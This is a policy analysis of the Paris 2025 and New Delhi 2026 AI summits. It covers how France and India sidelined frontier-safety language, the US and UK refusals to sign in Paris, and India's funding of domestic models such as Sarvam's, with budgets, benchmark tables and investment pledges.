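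The paragraph on safety begins with "Trust and Safety", a phrase technology companies use for the departments that moderate content. The signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits as essential to cooperation on AI safety, and "note" the voluntary commitments launched there. In diplomatic drafting, "note" means to acknowledge something without approving it. The signatories did not ask whether the companies had kept their promises, although the companies had agreed to report in Paris.

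On 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU also agreed to work out the thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model becomes severe, for example because the model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists France and its future co-chair, India, among the signatories. The Paris statement has no thresholds and no new date for them. Tallberg found that chairs sometimes keep a subject off the agenda, and the Seoul text is evidence of that here, because France had accepted the task and then drafted a statement that left it out.

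Two other passages are more favorable to French industry. In the first paragraph, the signatories describe their solutions as "focusing on open AI models", the kind Mistral was best known for. Their priorities include making innovation thrive by "avoiding market concentration driving industrial recovery and development". A comma seems to be missing after "concentration". As written, the governments want to avoid market concentration that drives industrial recovery, but the drafters presumably meant that a less concentrated market would help industry recover.

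In French usage at the time, "concentration" mostly referred to the large American companies. The clause therefore combines a complaint about Big Tech with a hope of industrial revival, much as the March 2024 report had done. It is decent evidence of how French officials thought about AI. But it is weak evidence that Mistral helped draft it, because the clause would suit almost any country without a company like Google, and most signatories don't have one.

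The clause is identical in the 30 January draft that Transformer printed, the copy from the Council of the European Union and the version the Élysée released on 11 February, as is nearly everything else. The texts differ mainly in one sentence on governance, where the Council's copy refers to mapping the field and the other two take note of discussions in international forums. More than one draft was probably in circulation, since the January draft matches the final version in that sentence and the Council's later copy doesn't. Either way, the substance was settled by the end of January.

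Before that, the organisers had been cutting material on other subjects as well as safety. Hersey (2025) reported in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* on 4 February that the latest EU drafts again contained less on human rights, job protection and the environment.

### What Washington asked for and what it got

According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, The Times reported on the first day of the summit that the United States had demanded that the text not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. Torchio (2025) lists the same three American objections in *The Paris Summit*, written for the European Policy Centre, but she may have taken them from The Times.

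| Subject of the US demand | Draft of 30 January | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | absent | absent |
| Environment | in the title, a priority and an energy observatory | unchanged |
| United Nations | resolutions, the Global Digital Compact, a planned dialogue and scientific panel | unchanged |

Of the three subjects, the United States got what it wanted only on safety, which was already missing from a draft dated ten days after Trump took office. American officials might have had it removed in those ten days, but France had been playing safety down since the previous spring and needed little persuading. France did not change its position on the other two subjects. Hersey even found that the late drafts gave more prominence to the UN and less to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

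The American reasons for refusing to sign are available only from press reports and Vance's speech. *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, in The Times, attributes the objection to the words "inclusive and sustainable", which the administration had tried to have removed. Coffey reported in *AI showcase pays off for France, but US tech scepticism endures* that Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French think tank Ifri, expected the refusal for the same reason. Transformer had predicted it the week before from the leaked draft. France could have improved its chances of getting the American signature by changing the statement's title, but it kept "Inclusive and Sustainable".

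### Vance's speech

Vance spoke to the leaders on 11 February, on his first trip abroad as vice president. TVC News quotes him as saying that his subject was AI opportunity. He said he had not come to talk about AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of ...".

He wanted American AI to remain the world's gold standard and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He argued that AI should be free of ideological bias and said his government would not let authoritarian states turn American systems into censorship tools. Without naming China, he accused such states of stealing AI and using it to strengthen their military intelligence.

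Much of the rest of Vance's speech was about Europe. He attacked the Digital Services Act, the EU law on how online platforms handle content, for making American companies police "so-called misinformation". He complained that the EU's data protection law burdened small firms with endless legal costs, and said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He left before von der Leyen gave her speech.

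EU governments had approved the statement five days earlier, so Vance's speech can't have influenced its wording. The speech did change how people remembered the summit, because a French event about opportunity ended with an American lecture on the same theme. Caroli observes that Vance and Macron agreed on much, including investment, energy and lighter rules. Macron had told the audience that Europe would simplify its regulation and had "to resynchronize with the rest of the world", according to DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025). Unlike Vance, he insisted after the speech that people would reject AI if no regulation gave them grounds to trust it.

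### Britain's separate reason

The British government said that it agreed with much of the statement but found it too vague on global governance and too thin on national security. It signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity the same day, so it probably did not share Washington's dislike of the word "sustainable". A British official told reporters that Britain had been unable to amend specific language, and contrasted the approach with Bletchley's, according to PYMNTS.

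The complaint about security is a fair criticism of the text. A footnote in the Élysée's version limits the statement to civil uses of AI, but the text describes this limit as the practice of earlier summits, and a criminal's use of a commercial chatbot to plan an attack would still count as civil. British ministers were plainly thinking about security, since within days Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

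This may not have been the whole reason. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, found it hard to see what in the text the government disagreed with. The Oxford commentary suggests that Britain wanted to stay close to the United States and already preferred lighter regulation than the EU's. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, who used to work at the AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that if the Americans refused to sign, Britain should seriously consider refusing too. A vague text that lacked security content gave Britain a respectable reason to refuse. If Vance had been ready to sign, Britain would quite possibly have signed despite its objections, as other governments that had been at Bletchley did.

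### France's own case for the change

The French organisers had reasons for the wider agenda that deserve a hearing apart from anything Mistral stood to gain.

The reason the French organisers gave most often was inclusion. By their count, only seven countries, including France, took part in all the main international AI initiatives, while 119 took part in none. Some 30 governments meeting, as at Bletchley, could not claim to speak for the rest. France made India co-chair, consulted about 40 countries and international institutions through a steering committee, and included more than 700 people in the working groups.

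The organisers also argued that AI was concentrating in a few private companies, which would leave most countries dependent on technology they didn't control. They proposed a platform for public-interest AI that would share datasets, open models and tools. Its founding countries were Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. Bruno Fuchs, who chairs the foreign affairs committee of the French National Assembly, put the budget of the related foundation at €2.5 billion over five years.

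Their brochure cites forecasts that the AI sector would need ten times as much energy in 2026 as in 2023, and calls for more frugal systems. A few pages earlier, it offers data-centre builders plentiful nuclear electricity, stable prices and faster permits. The two are compatible if the new centres replace ones that would have burned gas elsewhere, but the brochure describes its offer to builders in more detail than its call for frugality.

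On 5 February, Bouverot openly told Fuchs's committee that the summit had a clear economic objective, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI, and that it was a chance to promote French solutions and companies (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025). She also cited DeepSeek-R1, which had appeared two weeks before and seemed to match leading American models at much lower cost. In her view, this proved that open source gave newcomers a cheaper and more agile way to compete, the approach Mistral and the Paris research lab Kyutai had chosen.

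All of this explains well what France added, but it explains less well what was left out, because a summit can discuss jobs, energy and African languages and still keep a sentence on severe risks. Bouverot told Agence France-Presse, in a report that The News International carried, that she didn't want to spend the time "talking only about the risks", but few people had asked for that. A host has limited time and attention and has to drop something, but the thresholds needed only a new deadline, and several governments would have been glad to write the sentence on severe risks.

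### How much each cause explains

France's own choices explain most of the change. By the summer of 2024, it had renamed the summit, reduced safety to part of one of five themes, and put someone in charge whose commission had called the risks exaggerated. No foreign government forced these choices on France, and the most powerful one, the United States, was pushing for more emphasis on safety.

The American election mattered because it removed that resistance. Under a Democratic president, American negotiators would probably have pressed France to restore some coverage of frontier risks, and Britain would have had an ally. With Trump in office, nobody with comparable influence asked for it. The new administration also caused the American refusal, probably influenced the British one and set the tone of the last day, but it came too late to have chosen the agenda. DeepSeek came later still,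 and mainly gave the organisers a new example for an argument they had been making for a year.

The number of countries involved explains some of the vagueness, as the policy researcher Jessica Galissaire told Euronews (2025), and it fits the cuts to the language on human rights and job protection. It explains less well the loss of the severe-risk thresholds, which 27 countries had accepted in Seoul, although China signed in Paris and had not signed the Seoul text. There was also a broader turn toward growth, which the DFRLab analysis finds in both Brussels and Washington. European governments worried about their economies had little interest in another safety-focused summit like Bletchley, though France had turned toward growth before most of them.

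The evidence is less clear on which French motive counted most. Officials would have designed much the same event whether they sincerely thought loss of control was science fiction, wanted Europe to depend less on American companies, or hoped to fill the Grand Palais with investors, and many of them probably held all three views. The sovereignty argument is older than Mistral, so it can't have originated with the company. Bouverot stated the economic aim openly to parliament, and it fits best with the €109 billion announced on the eve of the summit. Industrial ambition, covering foreign data centres as well as French models, was probably the largest motive. Mistral's own interests played a smaller part, mostly through the arguments its people had brought to the commission in 2023 and 2024.

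## What did the Delhi summit do for India's own AI models?

In New Delhi, the government showed off models trained on computing power it had paid for through the IndiaAI Mission. The ministry in charge of that programme also organised the summit. At the Paris summit, by contrast, the French president recommended a company funded mostly by private investors.

Prime Minister Narendra Modi's cabinet approved the Mission on 7 March 2024, with a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore (about ₹104 billion, or $1.2 billion) over five years. PMIndia's *Cabinet Approves Ambitious IndiaAI Mission to Strengthen the AI Innovation Ecosystem* lists "tech sovereignty", greater competitiveness and showing the world how AI could serve social good among the aims. The breakdown below comes from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), an answer to a question in parliament.

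| Component | ₹ crore | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre (Indian models) | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Start-up financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Skills and university training | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application development | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe & Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |

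Safe & Trusted AI gets a fifth of what the Mission sets aside for overheads. Its first eight projects cover subjects such as bias, privacy and tools for auditing algorithms, and none has a title about misuse or loss of control. Such research costs far less than chips, so the share somewhat exaggerates the neglect. But the cabinet set these priorities two months before the Seoul summit and eight months before Trump's election, so India, like France, had chosen its direction before US policy changed.

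### The same ministry ran both

The government and its IT ministry organised the summit "under the IndiaAI Mission", according to *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Rai, 2026). Vinod Rai, a former Comptroller and Auditor General of India, admires the event and mentions this only in passing. The summit's declaration and other results are on the Mission's own website, under IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*.

The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had already announced several of the companies chosen to build Indian models. At the summit, he announced the AI companies' pledges and presented the summit's results at the closing press conference, according to Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes at Bharat Mandapam* (2026).

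Most governments would probably give an AI summit to their technology ministry, so the arrangement does not prove there was a plan. But it does change how we should look for influence. In France, the question was whether Mistral's people had persuaded officials. In India, the officials had picked the companies themselves, and the companies' success at the summit also reflected well on the ministry's own programme, so nobody needed to lobby officials to feature Indian models.

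### How the chips and the money were shared out

The Mission relies on private cloud and data-centre firms for its GPUs, the processors that train and run AI models. The firms bid to list their GPUs on a government portal, and start-ups and researchers rent them at a subsidised price. The first target was 10,000 GPUs. Digital India's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) announced more than three times that number within fifteen months of the cabinet's decision.

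Ordinary users get 40% off compute, which brings the price below ₹100 an hour, compared with $2.30 to $3 globally. Companies building foundation models pay nothing, according to Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models*.

The largest early subsidy went to Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru. Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs* puts it at ₹98.68 crore, while the Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) reports ₹246.72 crore in financial and computing support. The smaller figure is almost exactly 40% of the larger, so it was probably the usual discount on a bill the state later agreed to pay in full.

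The full bill for 4,096 of Nvidia's H100 chips for six months is about $27 million. That is just under ₹140, or roughly $1.50, per chip per hour if they ran day and night. The government had therefore got a price well below the global one even before any subsidy.

*India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI* notes that the ministry called for proposals to build models in January 2025, ten days after DeepSeek released R1. Sarvam came first out of an initial pool of 67 applicants, according to Indian Startup News' *Sarvam AI to receive access to more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs*. The ministry chose it on 26 April 2025 to build an open model with 120 billion parameters. By the end of April the ministry had received 506 proposals, though most were not for large language models, according to *IndiaAI Mission selects three new start-ups for building India's own foundation model*.

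Soket AI Labs, Gnani.ai and Gan.ai followed in May. A later round brought the number of builders to 12. BharatGen, a consortium based at the Indian Institute of Technology in Bombay, has benefited most. IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products* puts support for BharatGen at ₹900 crore to ₹988.6 crore, about four times Sarvam's and as much as half of the Mission's budget for models.

The state gets two things in return. Abhishek Singh, the head of the Mission, has said that the language models it sponsors will be made public so that other Indian firms can build on them. The government was also expected to take 1% to 2% of Sarvam's shares in exchange for the computing power, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake in AI Startup Sarvam*. At the company's valuation of $1.5 billion, that would be worth $15 million to $30 million. If the deal went through at the upper end, the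 government received shares worth roughly what it spent on Sarvam's chips, so much less of the support was a subsidy.

### The models

Sarvam launched two language models at the summit on 18 February 2026, one with 30 billion parameters and the other with 105 billion, a little short of the 120 billion originally planned. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only a few of their specialised parts. The 30-billion model uses 2.4 billion parameters at a time, according to *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a small Tamil model, so it needs little computing power for its size.

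Sarvam trained both models from scratch instead of adapting someone else's. The smaller one learned from 16 trillion tokens (fragments of words) and the larger from 12 trillion, drawn from web pages, computer code, mathematics and text in several languages. Sarvam then trained them on worked examples and finally by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. It did all of this in India using the Mission's computing power, according to Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*. The core engineering team had about 15 people.

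Sarvam also wrote its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces. A tokenizer designed for English tends to split Hindi or Tamil into many more pieces, which makes every answer slower and more expensive. Sarvam's covers the 22 languages listed in India's constitution and their 12 scripts. But the training text included only ten major Indian languages, according to the summary in daily.dev's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*. The models may therefore be less useful to speakers of the other twelve.

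BharatGen's Param2 is smaller, with 17 billion parameters, and also uses 2.4 billion of them at a time. It is a large improvement on the consortium's earlier Param-1, which had 2.9 billion parameters and handled only Hindi and English. BharatGen intends it as a step towards a trillion-parameter model.

Gnani.ai's Vachana is a set of voice tools for about a dozen languages, which is why descriptions of it range from speech recognition to voice cloning. Many people in India would rather talk to a phone than type on it, so Vachana may be at least as useful as another chatbot.

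The table compares the larger Sarvam model with three open models of broadly similar size, using scores from Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B*. GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-Next are Chinese, and GPT-OSS-120B is from OpenAI.

| Test | Sarvam-105B | GLM-4.5-Air | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 78.7 | 75.0 | 80.1 | 77.2 |
| Hard competition mathematics (Beyond AIME) | 69.1 | 61.5 | 51.0 | 68.0 |
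| Finding facts on the web (BrowseComp) | 49.5 | 21.3 | – | 38.0 |
| Customer-service tasks with tools (τ² Bench) | 68.3 | 53.2 | 65.8 | 55.0 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 45.0 | 57.6 | 50.6 | 60.9 |

This is a good result for a small team with a $27 million computing budget. The model leads on three of the five tests and is close to the best on science. It comes last on software repair, where the leading labs have found many of their paying customers. The 30-billion-parameter model is less impressive. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-30B* reports that it scores 45.7 on the customer-service test, below all four rivals of similar size. The best of them, GLM 4.7 Flash, scores 79.5.

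None of these rivals was at the frontier in February 2026. They were free models from OpenAI, Nvidia and Chinese developers, and the three in the table dated from the second half of 2025. On the customer-service test, the 105-billion-parameter model also beat DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o4-mini, according to Open Source For You's *Sarvam Releases 30B and 105B LLMs Under Apache 2.0* (2026). All three came out in the first half of 2025, and two were their makers' cheaper models. At the time of the summit, Sarvam was therefore about a year behind the leading labs' smaller models and further behind their best.

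The word "sovereign" also needs some qualification, because the chips were American. *Sarvam Brings Sovereign AI to 1.4 Billion People*, a marketing piece by Nvidia, says Sarvam also used the company's networking equipment, software libraries and datasets. India controls the finished weights and can run them without anyone's permission, which is worth having, but it could not have trained the models without a foreign supplier.

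### Sarvam's week

The exhibition was open to the public, and attendance estimates range from 300,000 to 600,000. The investment newsletter activatesignal, whose writers attended, reported in *3 Takeaways From the IndiaAI Summit* that Sarvam's pavilion drew bigger crowds than Google's or OpenAI's. Modi put on Sarvam's smart glasses on camera. Sarvam also launched a chat assistant called Indus and announced partnerships with Qualcomm, Bosch and the phone maker HMD to run its models on small devices.

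On 21 February, the last day of the summit, the government's Press Information Bureau published a paper devoted entirely to the AI company Sarvam. It quotes Amit Shah, one of Modi's most senior ministers, as saying that Sarvam showed why the future belongs to India. The paper describes Sarvam's products as a sales brochure would, including a return on investment of "up to 10x" for businesses that use its voice agents. This was a longer promotion than Macron's advice to download Le Chat.

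The same paper lists Sarvam's public contracts. The authority that runs Aadhaar, the national identity system, is using Sarvam's technology for voice services and fraud alerts. Two states are planning projects with the company: a 50-megawatt computing centre in Odisha and a research park with a 20-megawatt computing centre in Tamil Nadu. These agreements probably matter more to Sarvam than the crowds did, because it can cite its Aadhaar work to banks and ministries.

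The emphasis on home-grown technology also led to the week's best-known embarrassment. Galgotias University presented a robot dog as its own work, but the Chinese firm Unitree had made it.

### What the companies signed

On 19 February, after a speech by Macron, Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. He then called twelve company leaders to the stage by their first names. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026) shows that he began with Sundar Pichai of Google, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The last four were Indian, starting with Pratyush Kumar, a co-founder of Sarvam. Modi then joined them on stage.

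Thirteen developers signed, according to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a Carnegie India essay collection. The Indian signatories were Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket. The others included Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and the Canadian firm Cohere.

The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments contain two commitments. The first is to develop better measures of how people use AI across the economy, and to publish anonymised, aggregated findings by the next summit. The second is to improve how the companies test their systems in different languages and cultures. The minister also read out a third and a fourth, but these repeated the second. *The Big Picture* (2026), by the consultancy The Asia Group, says that signatories should report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a reporting scheme that began in the G7. Companies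 may choose their own tools and methods, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*, so a lab could satisfy either commitment with a fairly modest report.

*Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the think tank IAPS, calls the New Delhi commitments a retreat from the pledges companies signed in Seoul in 2024. Those companies promised to define the level at which risks become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. But IAPS also notes that several firms had still not published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul.

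The summit's commitment to testing models in Indian languages suited India's developers. A start-up without frontier models has little to contribute on the thresholds at which a model becomes too dangerous, but it knows a great deal about languages such as Marathi. The testing also encourages buyers to compare models in the languages where a company like Sarvam does best. But the commitment may hurt Sarvam in the longer run, because it gives Google and OpenAI a reason to improve in the languages Sarvam depends on. Many people who speak those languages would benefit from that, whichever company they used.

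### The $200 billion

Investment pledges made in New Delhi totaled more than $200 billion according to the Carnegie India account and more than $250 billion according to others. The table lists the largest pledges and some of the better-known partnerships.

| Company | Pledge or deal | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance Industries (India) | $110 billion over seven years | data centres and a national computing network |
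| Adani (India) | $100 billion by 2035 | data centres running on renewable power |
| Microsoft (US) | $50 billion by 2030, across the Global South | AI infrastructure; an existing plan |
| Google (US) | $15 billion | AI hub in Visakhapatnam; an existing plan |
| OpenAI (US) with TCS (India) | 100 megawatts, perhaps rising to 1 gigawatt | data centre with OpenAI as first customer |
| Blackstone (US) and partners | $600 million | controlling stake in Neysa, an Indian AI cloud firm |
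| Anthropic (US) with Infosys (India) | no sum given | Claude models for telecoms, finance and other industries |

Two Indian conglomerates pledged $210 billion, which is most of even the higher total and enough to make a large headline figure without foreign money. In Paris, foreigners had promised most of the money. The Indian pledges cover such long periods that few people will check whether the companies deliver. Google and Microsoft repeated plans they had already announced.

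Indian-owned data centres may not mainly run Indian models. Adani is building on partnerships with Google and Microsoft, and TCS, part of the Tata group, is building for OpenAI. Two weeks earlier, the government's budget had encouraged foreign use by giving overseas cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 if they serve the world from Indian data centres. The tax holiday could easily be worth more to them than everything the Mission has spent on models.

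Michael Kratsios, the White House official who led the American delegation, told governments that they could be sovereign by owning and using the best technology, with the United States as their partner. His offers included a "National Champions Initiative" to fit partner countries' companies into a set of American chips, models and software. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes this as a message about exports. India meanwhile joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chips and critical minerals. Fortune took the move as a sign of much warmer relations after a quarrel over Russian oil.

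### After the summit

Sarvam released the weights of both models in March 2026, under a licence that lets anyone use them commercially. In June it raised $234 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, according to CNA's *Indian AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million* (2026). HCLTech, a large Indian IT services company, invested $150 million in the round and will work with Sarvam on models for its clients around the world. In February, two of HCLTech's competitors had instead partnered with American companies, TCS with OpenAI and Infosys with Anthropic.

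Investors put $399 million into Indian-language AI start-ups in 2026 up to late October, and $345 million of it went to Sarvam, according to *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports* (Das, 2026). The Mission had backed 12 builders, but private investors put most of their money into Sarvam, leaving $54 million for all the other start-ups.

In November, Sarvam released a model for quick business decisions that answers in 44 milliseconds and can run on customers' own machines, according to Webindia123's *Sarvam launches AI decision model with 44-millisecond response time* (2026). It also hired Sashikumar Sreedharan, a former head of Google Cloud in India, as its president. Business Today's *Sarvam's next big bet* (2026) presents the appointment as a turn from research toward sales, and sales as the harder test.

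Sarvam unveiled an upgraded 105-billion-parameter model on 22 November. Based on its own benchmark tests, the company claims that the model performs about as well as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at less than a fifth of the price (Faisal, 2026, *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model*). It costs ₹25, less than 30 US cents, per million output tokens. Kumar, Sarvam's co-founder, called it one of the best "Flash-Lite class" models. Flash-Lite is Google's budget line, so he places Sarvam's best model among the cheap, fast ones. That is far from the frontier, but it is a sensible position for a company that sells to Indian call centres and government offices.

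The government's part of the programme has moved more slowly. At the summit it set a target of 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026. In mid-October, Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support* still put the number at just over 38,000. Unless that page was badly out of date, the government will miss the target by a wide margin.

### Champions, investment or wider use?

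India's official position is that the summit was about wider use of AI. Nidhi Singh, in the Carnegie India collection, writes that it focused much more on putting AI to work for people whom technology had served badly than on who builds the most capable language model. Her account is well supported. The government published 170 examples of AI in fields such as health, farming and education, and launched a shared library of projects that other countries could copy. Policy Circle's *AI Impact Summit 2026 puts deployment ahead of slogans*, by the economist Ravindran AM, says that building cheap, reliable models in Indian languages is a narrower aim than winning the frontier race but a "more serious" one.

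But a government that cared only about use would not have needed to train models from scratch. One example from the investment newsletter is Emergent, a Bengaluru company that builds on other firms' models and reached $100 million in annual revenue within eight months. The Mission has set aside almost three times as much for Indian models as for applications, before counting the chips. One defense of this spending is that foreign labs may neglect smaller languages or might one day cut off access. Both fears are reasonable, and the second is about sovereignty.

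The newsletter makes that case by comparing AI models to space and nuclear programmes, where a country wants the ability for its own sake and accepts that some projects will fail. Rai similarly argues that India is moving from IT services to making the underlying technology. Both are persuasive about India's ambition but say little about what happens if its models stay a year or more behind.

The Indian critics mostly accept the ambition but question the method. Ravindran writes that chips, cloud services and research remain concentrated abroad, and that India can reduce this dependence but not end it. Konark Bhandari of Carnegie India wants India to put less effort into a "sovereignty moonshot" and instead find bottlenecks in the hardware supply chain, such as the packaging and testing of processors, and use its strength there to bargain. His colleague Charukeshi Bhatt thinks discussion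 of inclusion starts too late, with datasets, when the shortage is of people and institutions producing and digitising material in the languages.

Adarsh Ranjan, in the same collection, objects to the data centres. He estimates that each megawatt uses 25.5 million litres of water a year, so the TCS site would need about 25 billion litres a year at its full capacity of one gigawatt. Most of India's data centres are in cities already short of water. A few weeks before the summit, the government itself warned in its economic survey of the strain on groundwater and the electricity grid. Ranjan finds no binding rules to deal with it.

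India was promoting national champions, and Sarvam is a better example of one than Mistral. The state chose it, paid its computing bill, gave it public contracts, advertised it and put it on stage with the prime minister. But the sums were tiny compared with the data-centre pledges, and most of the help came before the summit or outside it. Sarvam had its chips ten months before the summit because of DeepSeek and the Mission. The summit gave it a launch date and an audience that no start-up could have bought, and HCLTech's money came four months later.

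Foreign investment was a bigger part of the summit than India's own models, and in pursuing it the government protected its champion, Sarvam, less than its speeches implied. It welcomed OpenAI and Anthropic into partnerships with the IT companies that could have been Sarvam's best route to customers. In *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), the consultancy DGA Group expects future hosts to seek economic returns after seeing what India secured. If they do, they will more likely have in mind investments such as those by Reliance and Google than Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter language model.

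## Why does the Delhi declaration not mention safety or risk?

The New Delhi declaration, which has fewer than 1,000 words, does not use the words "safety" or "risk". It also omits "frontier", "harm", "inclusive", "climate" and "United Nations". The governments at the Paris summit had already left severe risks out of their statement, but they kept the word "safety" in a few places. Ten weeks before the Delhi summit opened, the people preparing its safety theme were still planning an "AI Safety Commons", so the word was dropped late in the preparations.

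None of the signatories seems to have explained publicly why the declaration does not mention safety or risk, so the reasons have to be inferred from its text, the order of events and what the largest signatories said they wanted.

### What the governments agreed to

India chaired all seven working groups, most of them with one or two other countries. The co-chairs in the table come from the website of Sunil Abraham, an Indian technology-policy researcher. The headings and verbs come from the declaration that the Indian Ministry of External Affairs published.

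| Working group | Co-chairs with India | Heading in the declaration | What the signatories do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI Resources | Egypt, Kenya | Democratizing AI Resources | take note of the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Economic Development and Social Good | Indonesia, Netherlands | Economic Growth and Social Good | take note of the Global AI Impact Commons |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Brazil, Japan | Secure and Trusted AI | recognize the development of the Trusted AI Commons, and its guidance note |
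| Science | none listed | Science | take note of a network of AI-for-science institutions |
| Inclusion for Social Empowerment | Nigeria, Switzerland | Access for Social Empowerment | take note of the development of an unnamed platform |
| Human Capital | Philippines, Rwanda | Human Capital | take note of principles for reskilling and a workforce playbook |
| Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency | France | Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | recognize a set of guiding principles; take note of an infrastructure playbook |

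Each part of the declaration begins with a sentence or two on why its subject matters, then turns to what the working group produced. The signatories "take note" six times, which in diplomatic drafting means acknowledging that something exists without saying whether they approve of it. In 2001, the UN General Assembly declared the phrase neutral in its own texts (decision 55/488). To "recognize" something is slightly more favorable, but the signatories recognize only the "development" of the Trusted AI Commons, which means only that it is being developed.

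The declaration is not binding on anyone, and it uses the word "voluntary" ten times and "non-binding" three times. The closest it comes to a promise is at the end, where governments "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations".

This caution lets a government endorse the declaration without joining anything in it, and most endorsers did that. The ministry's list has grown to 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Only 22 countries and UNICEF endorsed the Trusted AI Commons, according to *India AI Summit*, a commentary by Varsha Radhakrishnan for CPPR, a think tank in Kochi. The 22 countries include Brazil, Britain, Canada, France, Japan and Nigeria, but not the United States. The EU reportedly held back from some of the projects because it thought they duplicated UN work, according to DGA Group.

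The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is the main product of the access agenda. It is meant to widen access to the basic resources of AI, such as computing power, data and open models, support innovation suited to local needs, and make national AI industries more resilient. Radhakrishnan counts 22 countries supporting it, while Singh and colleagues count 25 countries and international organisations. The Charter's own supporters call it voluntary, so The Asia Group overstates its force by describing it as "committing nations" to expand affordable access.

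In *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means*, Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026), two advocates of open technology, find the declaration's access agenda empty because it contains no concrete commitment to open-source AI or shared digital resources. They contrast it with recent trade agreements, including one between the United States and India, that oblige governments to change their rules so that data and commercial digital services can cross borders freely. Governments can evidently agree on firm obligations about technology when trade is at stake, but in New Delhi they didn't try to do so on either access or safety.

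### The safety commons that became a trusted commons

The declaration's two paragraphs on "Secure and Trusted AI" call for AI that is "secure, trustworthy and robust", whereas the Paris statement used the phrase "ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The Delhi declaration says it remains important to understand "the potential security aspects", but does not specify whether it means hacking, terrorism or a model that nobody can control. It lists voluntary measures led by industry first among the remedies, ahead of technical solutions and policies "that enable innovation".

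The Trusted AI Commons has more safety content than this wording suggests. Radhakrishnan describes it as an open repository of benchmarks, tools for evaluating models, methods for reducing bias, and frameworks for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It is for any country, but especially for those that can't afford to build such tools. A regulator in Tanzania, for example, could use it to check whether an AI system treats people fairly before the government buys it. India is to host a small secretariat, and a steering group is to meet informally twice a year.

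On 9 December 2025, the Indian government was calling this project the AI Safety Commons, according to Press Information Bureau's *IIT Madras and IndiaAI Mission to Host Global Conclave* (2025). The Safe and Trusted AI group, chaired by the computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran, met in Chennai over the next two days. Mohammad Safirulla, a director of the IndiaAI Mission, said there that the group's discussions would "feed directly" into outcomes for the leaders' declaration, according to IIT Madras (2025). The agenda included a panel on why developing countries needed an AI Safety Commons.

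The name had changed by 10 February 2026, when the Council of the European Union circulated a revised draft containing "Trusted AI Commons" and the heading "Secure and Trusted AI". DGA Group, a consultancy, writes that the renaming happened "during negotiations" and that outside pressure appears to have softened some provisions. It doesn't name a source or the government that applied the pressure.

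The draft and the published declaration are almost identical. Editors corrected "complimentarily" to "complementarity" and "fostering" to "foster", changed the spelling of "centered", added a comma, and replaced the placeholders with the list of endorsers. None of these edits changed the meaning of a sentence, so negotiators had settled the substance before the leaders met. The draft was labelled "revised", so there must have been an earlier version, but none seems to have leaked, unlike the French draft in 2025. It is therefore unknown whether the declaration ever contained the word "safety".

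The draft's wording hadn't changed since 10 February, so India probably published the declaration a day late to collect more signatures. On the Friday, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw told reporters that more than 70 countries had signed and that he hoped to pass 80. "We are just trying to maximize the number", he said, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*.

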